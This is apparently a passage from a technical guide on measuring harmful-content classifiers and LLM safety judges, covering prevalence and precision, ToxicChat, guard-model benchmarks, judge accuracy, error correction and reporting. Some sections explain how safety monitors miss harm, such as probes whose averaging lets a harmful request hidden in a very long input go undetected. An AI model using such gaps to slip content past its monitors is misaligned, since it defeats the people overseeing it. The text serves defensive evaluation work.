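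Real harmful examples are hard to find by random sampling. Padhi and colleagues ran an early version of their classifier on unlabelled conversations, and it flagged only 409 of 11,000 replies as unsafe. They then had people label the 1,000 texts on which it was least certain, 400 that it had labelled unsafe and 600 that it had labelled safe. This method finds borderline texts with little labelling, but it can't find a kind of harm that the classifier confidently labels safe. Some of the labelling budget should therefore go to randomly chosen texts, and some to searches for the kinds of harm on the list that have no real examples yet. Any real text used in training or in a generator's prompt has to stay out of the final test.

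## Testing on real inputs

Mazza and Levi's classifier for health advice did much better on a synthetic test than on a human-made one, and live traffic can differ from both. A test score depends on which texts the test contains, the labellers' rule for what counts as harmful, and the share of texts that are harmful. All three can change when a classifier goes into use, and the effect of a change in the share of harmful texts is easy to calculate.

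### What happens to precision when harm is rare

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a balanced test of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless texts, it correctly flags 4,750 and wrongly flags 50, so its precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) is 99%. Now suppose it screens 100,000 real messages, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. It correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so its precision is only about 9%.

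In general, with prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $\text{FPR}$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The same classifier gets very different F1 scores at different levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.97 |
| 7% | 88% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 49% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.16 |

An F1 score from a balanced test is a poor guide to precision in use, because precision depends on how common harmful content is. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on this in the same way, so they are better figures to carry over, provided the test texts are similar to those seen in use.

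If one text in 1,000 is harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct. Most tests are too small to measure such a rate. If a test contains 500 harmless texts and the classifier wrongly flags five, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, so precision in use could be from 4% to 23%.

A precision of 9% would be terrible for a filter that bans users automatically, but it may be quite good for one that picks out messages for a second check. Someone would then have to read 1,094 messages instead of 100,000 to find the 95 harmful ones.

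### Real chatbot messages

*TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a random sample of the opening messages that users sent to a popular public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. The demo's terms allowed the operators to share conversations. The researchers removed noise, the few non-English messages and any personal details they could find.

To save work, the ToxicChat researchers ran Perspective on the first 7,599 messages and treated the 4,668 that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading them. Two of the four researchers read each remaining message and settled disagreements by discussion. The team later labelled another 2,756 messages by hand. The finished dataset has 10,166 messages, 7.1% of them toxic.

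They then tested existing detectors on the human-labelled messages in half of the data. Most had been trained on social media or other public comments. The last three rows of the table show RoBERTa, a small language model, after training on different data.

| Detector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3 | 11.7 |
| Perspective | 90.9 | 2.7 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 |
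| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw comments | 57.1 | 19.0 |
| RoBERTa, six older datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa, other half of ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 |

People on social media mostly post their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A toxic message to a chatbot can be a polite request for something abusive, with no abusive words in it.

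Perspective's recall was only 2.7% at the recommended threshold of 0.7, in large part because of the threshold. Its scores did rank toxic messages above most others, and in a trial with 48 toxic messages, only one scored below 0.04. But a threshold of 0.04 would be useless for a filter, because 39% of the first batch scored above it.

The advantage of training on ToxicChat is probably somewhat smaller than reported. The researchers split the messages at random into training and test halves, so both came from the same site in the same two weeks, and prompts that many users copied could appear in both. A test on messages from a later month or another chatbot would have been more informative.

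#### Recent guard models

Guard models have improved much since then, but ToxicChat is still hard for them. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a guard model with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial texts count as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents another guard model and reports its score on ToxicChat. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin reran these models in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026). The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

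| Guard model | ToxicChat, published | ToxicChat, 2026 rerun | SimpleSafetyTests, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 58 (mode not separated) | 99.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | – | 97.4 |
| OpenGuardrails | 79.1 | 56 | 98.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 30 | 99.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.3 | 26 | 98.0 |

SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 plainly harmful requests. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score, so the last column does not measure false alarms.

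The two Qwen modes show how much a score can depend on the definition of harm. Loose mode scores 14 points higher than strict mode on ToxicChat but 15 points lower on Aegis, another public test. Qwen Team's reported average of 90.0 for the 8B model uses the better mode for each of seven tests, but an operator has to choose one mode in advance. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86.

The rerun's scores may differ from the published ones because it included more messages. It covered all 5,083 messages in the test half, including those that Perspective had set aside, whereas Lin and colleagues scored only the ones that people had labelled. If the published scores also cover only those labelled by people, the rerun had roughly 2,300 extra messages, all labelled non-toxic, so any flag on them counted as a false alarm. For Qwen3Guard in strict mode, false alarms on 4–9% of the extra messages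 would account for the whole drop.

This explanation works less well for Llama Guard 4, which would have had to flag about a fifth or more of the extra messages. That seems too many for texts that Perspective rated as almost certainly harmless. Oblakov and colleagues warn that an unexpectedly low score may come from the way their program ran a model, and this could be such a case. Until someone publishes the verdicts themselves, scores from the two sources shouldn't go into the same ranking.

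Public tests can also leak into training data. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 3.2% of the ToxicChat messages and 21.3% of the requests in Aegis 2.0 overlapped with their own model's training data. Removing the overlap changed the model's F1 on ToxicChat by at most 0.017. This suggests that exact copies had little effect on the ToxicChat score, but the scan couldn't detect translations or reworded versions.

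### Harms that public tests leave out

Some harms aren't on public tests. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guard model and searches customers' traffic for harmful messages that the model misses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Sangfor employees, introduces test sets for three such harms, built mostly from real traffic. Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 21 for misinformation about territorial sovereignty, 55 for misinformation that could cause physical injury and 63 for help with gambling. On six public tests, it scored between 68 and 96.

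The researchers deliberately made the comparison hard by picking harms that Sangfor's own model had missed. A guard model may also score badly because its policy permits the content. Gambling advice, for example, is legal in many places, so a classifier that allows it may be working as intended. The results do show that a classifier can have a high average on public tests and still miss a harm that those tests don't contain.

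Ming and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for synthetic training data. For each new harm, they gave language models at least 30 examples and had them write roughly 4,000 texts, some harmful and some harmless but closely related. The F1 scores of Sangfor's model on the three harms rose from 22, 61 and 52 to 99, 99 and 98. The test sets excluded the examples given to the language models. So a classifier trained on synthetic texts can do very well on real ones once somebody has found the gap, at least for a narrow kind of harm.

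Differences between subjects can be just as large on a synthetic test. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned more than 150 official policies into rules and had language models write texts that broke or followed them. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity but 5.3 on rules from the EU AI Act. An operator in a regulated industry should therefore use results on the relevant rules rather than the average.

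### Very long inputs

A real input can also differ from the test in length. Kramár and colleagues tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes' training data contained short requests, conversations of several turns, and harmless traffic from one Google product. The tests used harmless traffic from another product and several kinds of input that were absent from most probes' training data, including long inputs. The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

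The table gives error rates in percent. The attention probes use learned weights to set how much each token counts towards the score. The windowed probe takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

| Classifier | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | Harmful conversations missed | False alarms on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
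| Attention probe, short training | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, long inputs added | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Windowed attention probe, short training | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The simplest probe fails because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. If the request has 100 tokens and appears with 100 others, the average is +2, which counts as harmful. With 899,900 other tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for an input with no harmful request.

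Taking a maximum avoids this dilution but raises the risk of false alarms, since a longer input has more places where a high score can occur by chance. One probe that used a maximum caught every long harmful request but also flagged 82% of long harmless inputs, a problem that a developer who tested only for misses would not have found.

Adding long inputs to the training data reduced the attention probe's miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. The windowed probe got most of the same benefit from training on short inputs alone. Although all the probes had trained on multi-turn conversations, the four in the table still missed between 26% and 63% of the harmful ones.

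Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and sends those with middling scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of inputs going to Flash, the pair had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The pair also misses any harmful text that the probe scores very low, because that text is never sent to Flash. Probes trained on short inputs gave such scores to long harmful ones.

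However, the researchers made the long inputs by combining short requests with whole code repositories, close to the maximum length that Gemini accepts, so these inputs were not typical traffic. A classifier might miss far fewer harmful requests in inputs of 20,000 tokens, and an operator can check this by grouping test results by input length.

### Replies that another judge had flagged

Judges that score benchmarks face similar changes, because researchers often check a judge on replies from some models and then use it on replies from others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges against 6,642 human labels of replies that four open models gave to 100 HarmBench requests. Some replies answered the plain request, and others came after an attack. People rated each reply from 1 to 5, and replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

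For the main comparison, the researchers chose 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. Four judges labelled them, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3. Their accuracy averaged 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Guessing would give 50%. On Llama 3.1's replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right only 45% of the time.

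The judges' accuracy here was measured only on replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so it doesn't represent their accuracy on ordinary traffic or on all the replies in the experiment. The researchers had people label only the flagged replies because most of the others were refusals or irrelevant, and labelling them would have used up the budget. But this removed the easy cases and kept the replies that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, which other judges are likely to get wrong too.

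The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and that a first judge flags 90 of them along with 90 harmless replies. If a second judge is right on 110 of the 180 flagged replies and on 800 of the other 820, its accuracy is 91% on the full set but only 61% on the flagged replies.

This kind of selection probably explains much of the conflict with the test by Eiras and colleagues, in which HarmBench's classifier was right on 83 of 100 original replies and Llama Guard 3 was right on 92. The rating rule may also explain some of it, because it counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even partly or with instructions that wouldn't work. A judge that requires usable information would disagree with many of those labels even if it applied its own standard correctly.

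The paper reports that 78% of the labelled replies were harmful and 22% harmless, but these percentages appear to be swapped, since it counts 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones. The counts also fit its statement that there were fewer replies at each higher rating. If the counts are correct, only about 22% of the labelled replies that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmful. Treating a judge's flags as confirmed harm can therefore be seriously misleading, and running a second judge over these replies would have helped very little.

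False positives become a bigger problem when a tester tries the same request many times and counts a success as soon as the judge flags one reply. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless replies would produce at least one false flag 63% of the time. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before concluding that a model has produced something harmful.

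Nobody labelled the replies StrongREJECT passed, so the human labels can't be used to estimate how many of those replies were harmful. Labelling a small random sample of them would have made the study much more informative.

### Rewritten posts and invented comments

Not all the evidence points to a large gap between real and synthetic texts. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), Chu, Qu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. OpenAI's moderation service still flagged 184 of the rewritten posts. The researchers then gave chatbots nine ordinary tasks, such as translation or summarising, with either the real post or its rewritten version as material.

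The number of tasks that drew harmful replies did not differ significantly between real and rewritten posts. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies on an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks with real posts and 3.20 with rewritten ones, and no model's average differed by more than 0.1. But this measures how chatbots respond to harmful material, not how well classifiers detect it. The comparison also excluded the 16 posts that were no longer flagged after rewriting, which were the ones where rewriting had changed a classifier's verdict.

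Rewriting a real post is much easier for a language model than inventing one. The real post supplies the topic, target, intention and amount of detail, so the model only has to change the wording. A model that invents posts has to supply all of these itself, and it can leave out a whole kind of post without anyone noticing. The comparison therefore supports rewriting real texts, but it gives little support to the main dataset of Chu and colleagues, which consists of 1,357 texts that a language model invented from a list of categories.

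Invented texts can also make a harder test than existing datasets. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* gave language models invented personas, each with a background, interests and a way of provoking people, and had them comment in real Reddit threads. Four detectors caught an average of 13.5% of these comments, compared with 24–29% of the comments in two older trolling datasets. When the personas instead followed the categories of CADD, an older dataset of abusive comments, the detectors caught 31% of the new comments, compared with 63% of those in CADD.

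A test can be harder without being more realistic. In one example, a commenter mocks Korean pop stars' usernames by comparing them to plastic surgery. Many moderation policies would allow this unpleasant comment, so some of the "misses" may be correct under the detector's own policy. The comparison includes only harmful comments, so it can't show whether a detector that caught more of them would also raise more false alarms. The detectors tested were OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and the first two versions of Llama Guard, and newer ones may do better.

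Synthetic tests can thus be easier than real collections, as the health-advice test was, or harder. Operators can't predict the difference well enough to correct for it. They can use persona-based texts to look for weaknesses, but they need real messages to find out how common those weaknesses are.

### A sampling plan for rare harms

An operator with a million messages a month can't label them all, and with a purely random sample, most of the labeling effort would go to harmless messages. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 4,900 would contain about five harmful ones. Sampling by score band finds far more of them, and the results can then be weighted by band, as for flip rates.

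Here is an invented example with the same number of labels:

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (flagged) | 11,000 | 1,100 | 95 | 10 | 950 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 39,000 | 1,300 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Below 0.1 | 950,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 380 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,900 | 96 | | 980 |

If band $b$ contains $N_b$ messages, and people label $n_b$ of them and find $h_b$ harmful, the weight is $N_b/n_b$ and the estimated number of harmful messages is

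$$\hat{H} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{n_b}\,h_b$$

The estimated prevalence is 0.098%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 96 out of 4,900, or 2%, which is 20 times too high. The classifier's precision is 95 out of 1,100, or about 9%, and its estimated recall is 950 out of 980, or 97%.

The precision is reasonably well established, but the recall is not. Although none of the 2,500 messages sampled from the lowest band were harmful, up to 0.12% of the band could plausibly be harmful. That would be about 1,140 missed messages, and recall could be as low as 45%. One harmful message in the sample would have lowered the recall estimate from 97% to 70%. To rule out more than 50 missed messages in the lowest band, the operator would have to label about 57,000 messages from it and find none harmful.

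A test has to include unflagged messages, because it is risky to assume that very low scores are safe. Lin and colleagues made that assumption with Perspective scores and missed one of 48 toxic messages in their trial, a result consistent with a miss rate of up to 11%. This does limited damage in a dataset where 7% of messages are toxic, but for a rare harm, the missed messages could be most of what the operator needs to know about.

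A second source of information can reduce the labelling needed for the search. The operator can create a separate band for unflagged messages that users have reported or that a different kind of classifier flags, and label a large share of it. Ming and colleagues measure the distance between each message and its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. They group messages that are unusually far away, and people review any group with at least 30 members. This can reveal a harm that nobody had listed, though it will miss one with only a few examples.

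Every message must belong to exactly one band, and each band needs a random sample, including the band with no warning signs. Texts found by keyword search can reveal weaknesses, but they have no known weight, so they shouldn't go into the estimate.

Before labelling starts, long inputs and conversations of several turns should have their own bands, because the probes missed so many of them. Languages and customer groups may need their own bands too. The sample should cover several weeks, and the operator should limit the number of messages from any one user so that one person doesn't dominate the results. If heavy users then have a smaller chance of selection, the weights have to correct for that too.

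The labellers should not see the classifier's score, which could influence them. Two people should read any message from the unflagged bands that a labeller marks as harmful, because each one has a large effect on the results. They should also check some of the messages labelled harmless. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for mistakes only among messages labelled non-toxic, which could catch missed toxic messages but not messages wrongly labelled toxic.

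#### Protecting the people who wrote the messages

Real messages can contain names, health details and confessions, and the rare messages in a sample may be the most private. The operator needs a legal basis for reading them and should collect no more than the test requires. Lin and colleagues labelled all their messages themselves rather than using crowd workers, partly because some personal details might have remained. They also required people to request access to the dataset.

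Automatically removing names and addresses is a sensible first step, but it can change a message's correct label. For example, a message that publishes someone's home address is harmful because of the address. Replacing personal details with invented ones of the same kind preserves the correct label better than deleting them. A small trained team can then label the messages on a secure system, keep the scores and labels, and delete the texts after a fixed period.

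An operator who can't keep the messages that long could have a model rewrite them, as Chu and colleagues did with forum posts. The rewriting should happen inside the same secure system, and the classifier should score both versions before the original is deleted. If the error rates differ, the rewritten messages are not a good substitute, and the operator should keep the classifier's results on the originals as the record of its performance. Someone also has to check that the rewritten messages no longer identify anyone, since a rare story can identify its author even without a name.

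## Reporting a harmful-content rate with its uncertainty

Developers usually publish a harmful-content rate as a single percentage, sometimes with an interval that accounts only for which texts were sampled. If a classifier flags 33% of 3,000 texts, that interval is about ±1.7 points. Another team could label the same texts with a different model or a slightly different setup and get a rate far outside that range.

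### How far the setup can move a rate

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions the same and varied three features of the task. Each model answered the two questions separately or together, in either order. It received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and it gave labels with or without a confidence score. These choices make 12 task designs, and each model ran every design three times.

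The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same model and design, 0.76 between two designs, and 0.54 between a model and the majority of human raters. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. A team that only repeated its own setup would have missed nearly all of this variation.

The researchers separate the sources of variation with this model:

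$$\hat{p}_{mdr} = \mu + \eta_m + \delta_d + \zeta_{md} + \epsilon_{mdr}$$

Here $\hat{p}_{mdr}$ is the rate from model $m$ with design $d$ in run $r$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The other terms are the effect of the model ($\eta_m$), the average effect of the design ($\delta_d$), the extra effect of that design on that model ($\zeta_{md}$) and the variation between runs ($\epsilon_{mdr}$). Task-design variance combines the variances of $\delta_d$ and $\zeta_{md}$. The design effect is the total variance divided by the variance from sampling tweets alone. The table adds one source of variance at a time and gives standard deviations (SD) in percentage points.

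| Source added | Offensive language, SD | Design effect so far | Hate speech, SD | Design effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 57.7 | 5.72 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 76.7 | 6.93 | 110.6 |

Including all four sources widens the 95% interval for hate speech from ±1.7 points to ±17.7. Task design mattered more than the model for offensive language, but less for hate speech. For a team that has already chosen a model, 45.5 is the more relevant design effect for hate speech, because 110.6 also includes variation from the choice of model.

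The standard deviations are a better guide for other studies than either figure, because the design effect depends on the number of texts. More texts reduce the sampling variance but not the variance from the design and model. With the same standard deviations, the design effect for hate speech would be about 12 with 300 tweets and about 1,100 with 30,000.

Even those figures are probably too high for a good current model on ordinary traffic. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was by far the least stable of the seven models. Batching lowered the offensive-language rate by an average of 5.9 points across all seven, but by only 3.5 points when Llama is excluded. None of the design changes moved GPT-5.4's hate-speech rate by more than 3.6 points on average. The models labelled nearly 80% of the tweets offensive, so the set probably contained far more borderline hate speech than most real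 traffic does.

The direction of the effects is hard to predict. Batching raised the hate-speech rate for three models and lowered it for four. It also cuts costs by about 76%, so an operator might adopt it to save money and then mistake the shift in the rate for a change in users' behaviour.

People's labels also depend on the task design. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the task, none of which asked for confidence. The standard deviation between versions was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Across the six LLM designs that also didn't ask for confidence, it was 4.6 and 5.1 points, so LLMs were 1.4 to 1.9 times as sensitive to the design. The gap in design effects is much larger (13 to 15 for people, 76.7 and 110.6 for LLMs), but the LLM figures include the choice among seven models. Testing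 a design on people also doesn't show how it will affect an LLM. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered people's offensive-language rate by 6.0 points and raised the LLMs' rate by 2.7.

A model's stated confidence can help identify unstable labels, so the paper's conclusion that it doesn't reveal them is too strong. Low confidence identified tweets whose label changed between designs with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.93, depending on the model and task, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.93 on both tasks. But confidence doesn't show how far the overall rate would move under another design, and it is a poor guide to whether people would agree with the label. Stated confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement with the human majority by an average of 16 points for offensive language and 11 for hate speech, compared with 5 and 6 points for agreement with another design. Asking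 for a confidence score also raised the offensive-language rate by 2.3 points. Low-confidence labels are a sensible place to start a human review, but they can't replace running a second design.

### Correcting for known errors

To find out which rate is closest to the truth, the evaluator needs human labels, which also give the classifier's error rates. A classifier flags the harmful texts it doesn't miss, plus the harmless texts it wrongly flags. If the true harmful rate is $\pi$, the observed rate $r$ is on average

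$$r = \pi(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1-\text{FNR}-\text{FPR}}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's replies are harmful and that HarmBench's classifier labels all the replies with the error rates Eiras and colleagues measured for original replies and for stories.

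| Style | Missed | Falsely flagged | Observed rate | Corrected with its own error rates | Corrected with the other style's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 22% | 35.2% | 20% | 42.4% |
| Story | 36% | 14% | 24.0% | 20% | 3.0% |

Correcting the stories' observed rate of 24% with the error rates for original replies gives 3%, which is much further from the truth. A correction based on error rates from other data can therefore make the estimate less accurate. With the error rates for original replies, any observed rate below 22% gives a negative estimate of the true rate. A slightly negative estimate may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one suggests that the error rates don't apply.

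In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that the labelled texts can have a different harmful rate from the test texts, as long as the classifier's two error rates are the same on both. They acknowledge that differences in style or length could break this condition. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting each group and combining the results. Stories could be their own group, but someone would have to label enough of them.

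The labelled sample adds uncertainty of its own. If the evaluator measures the error rates on $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful texts, and the classifier then judges $n$ new ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\dfrac{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}{m_1}}{(1-\text{FNR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

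Eiras and colleagues used 50 harmless and 50 harmful labelled replies in their test. With that many labelled replies and 1,000 new ones in the original style, an estimated harmful-content rate of 20% has a 95% interval of about ±15 percentage points. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from having only 50 harmless labelled replies, so running the classifier on more new replies would barely narrow the interval.

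An evaluator who can get new labels may do better without the formula. Suppose people label 100 random replies from the set being measured, and the classifier judges those and 1,000 others. With the error rates for the original style, the approximate intervals are:

| Method | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| Correction formula, with error rates from the 100 labels | ±13 |
| Human labels alone | ±8 |
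| Human labels adjusted by the classifier (PPI++) | ±7 |

PPI++ starts from the harmful rate in the human-labelled sample and adds a fraction of the classifier's rate on the unlabelled replies minus its rate on the labelled ones. If the classifier flags 38% of the labelled replies but 35% of the others, the labelled sample probably contains slightly too many harmful replies, so the estimate moves down. PPI++ uses the fraction that minimises the estimate's variance, here about 0.4, which lowers the estimate by 1.2 points. If the classifier is poor, the fraction is small, so the classifier has little effect on the estimate.

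For a classifier this inaccurate, the correction formula gives a worse estimate than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues got the same result for seven LLM judges that predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred, though on an easier benchmark the corrected estimate was better than human labels alone. The formula is most useful when the classifier is accurate and its error rates clearly apply to the new texts. If harm is rare, sampling by score band is a better way to use the labels.

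### Is a fixed prompt enough for comparisons?

Someone who is only comparing two systems could object that this doesn't require any correction, since the same classifier and prompt will treat both systems alike. That is true if the classifier has the same error rates on both systems' replies. The difference between the observed rates is then, on average,

$$r_A - r_B = (1-\text{FNR}-\text{FPR})(\pi_A-\pi_B)$$

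As long as the classifier does better than guessing, it ranks models in the right order and only shrinks the gaps between them. With HarmBench's classifier and replies in the original style, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.6. This fits Zhang's finding that changing the prompt reversed few rankings. Random mistakes also change rankings little. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations, and the average rank correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

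The objection fails when the classifier's errors depend on which system wrote the reply. In the example with stories, a chatbot that answered in stories would look 11 points safer than an equally harmful one that didn't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a comparison can mislead even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their hypothetical case, two systems each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. But it misses 24% of A's harmful replies and 10% of B's, and wrongly flags 16% of A's harmless replies and 30% of B's, so the measured rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models.

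Applying one correction to both systems can make such a bias worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead under each method when Mistral Large judged the answers.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
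|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction turned a small lead into a large and apparently certain deficit. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval missed the true value. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers. Its value of 1 − FNR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, was only 0.09 on those answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this number, so a low value magnifies every error. Harm classifiers usually do better. HarmBench's classifier scores 0.66 on original replies and 0.50 on stories, but ShieldGemma scores only 0.26 on stories, so the denominator can be small in safety work too.

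### When to believe a difference

A comparison of two systems should use the same requests and the same rule for counting a harmful result. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. The difference between the published rates was therefore poor evidence about which method worked better.

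The difference between two harmful rates should also be larger than chance would produce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is one model's score and $N$ is the number of questions. For a 20% harmful rate on 400 requests, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. Wang's examples come from mathematics and coding, so for harmful rates this formula is only a quick check before computing a proper paired interval. Averaging several replies per request can make the comparison much more sensitive. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, it reduced the smallest significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

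Next, the evaluator needs the classifier's error rates for each system, from a random sample of that system's replies. The labellers shouldn't know which system wrote which reply. If both systems have the same true rate $\pi$, their measured rates will still differ by

$$r_A-r_B = \pi(\text{FNR}_B-\text{FNR}_A) + (1-\pi)(\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B)$$

When few replies are harmful, false positives cause nearly all of the gap in measured rates. With a true rate of 5%, a 3-point difference in false positive rates creates a gap of almost 3 points, while the same difference in false negative rates creates a gap of only 0.15 points. Most of the labelling should therefore go to harmless replies.

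A difference between models is credible if it is clearly larger than sampling and unequal error rates could produce, and if it keeps its direction under every reasonable prompt. If the direction changes between prompts, the order of the models is unknown. Small differences need the most care. In Fiedler's mathematics test, Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the raw verdicts put it 4.6 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check for unequal judge quality found no clear difference between the models, so a narrow lead can still be wrong after passing such a check.

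The same rules apply when tracking one system over time. Keeping the prompt and classifier version fixed helps the operator spot a sudden change. But a new chatbot version may write in a different style, so the operator should label a fresh sample before concluding that the chatbot has become safer.

### One number or a range

A single rate with an interval works well when the policy is settled and people have labelled a random sample. With PPI++, for example, the estimate depends mainly on the human labels, so changing the grading prompt affects the width of the interval much more than the estimate.

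A range across prompts is more informative than a single rate when such labels are missing or when the definition leaves an important case open, as it did for copyright in Zhang's study. For example, a report could give DeepSeek V3's harmful rate as "between 13% and 38% under 12 prompts." A range can still support a decision. If a developer has promised a harmful rate below 10%, results between 4% and 7% are encouraging, while results between 4% and 15% are inconclusive. But the range isn't a confidence interval, and it widens as prompts are added, so the report should give the result for each prompt, not just the lowest and highest.

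Publishing every result also makes it harder to choose a convenient one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models and several prompts to label data for 37 social-science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Even without deliberate selection, a randomly chosen setup with one of the best models gave the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, mostly by missing a real effect. The error rate approached 70% for results near the usual significance threshold.

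These percentages don't transfer directly to safety benchmarks, because the hypotheses concerned matters such as differences between political parties. But a developer with 12 grading prompts has much the same freedom to choose. The type of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, which suggests no style of prompt was reliably safer. Developers should pick the main prompt before seeing any harmful rates and publish the others as checks.

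### What to publish

Another team should be able to repeat the measurement and see which choices might have affected it. That requires at least the following:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | System prompt, user message, definition of harm, output format and number of texts per call |
| Model version | Exact version of the classifier, date of use, temperature and number of runs |
| Threshold | Its value, and the data used to choose it |
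| Parse failures | Number of unreadable verdicts for each system and prompt, and how the evaluator counted them |
| Rewordings tried | Every prompt and task design, with its result, including those the evaluator rejected |
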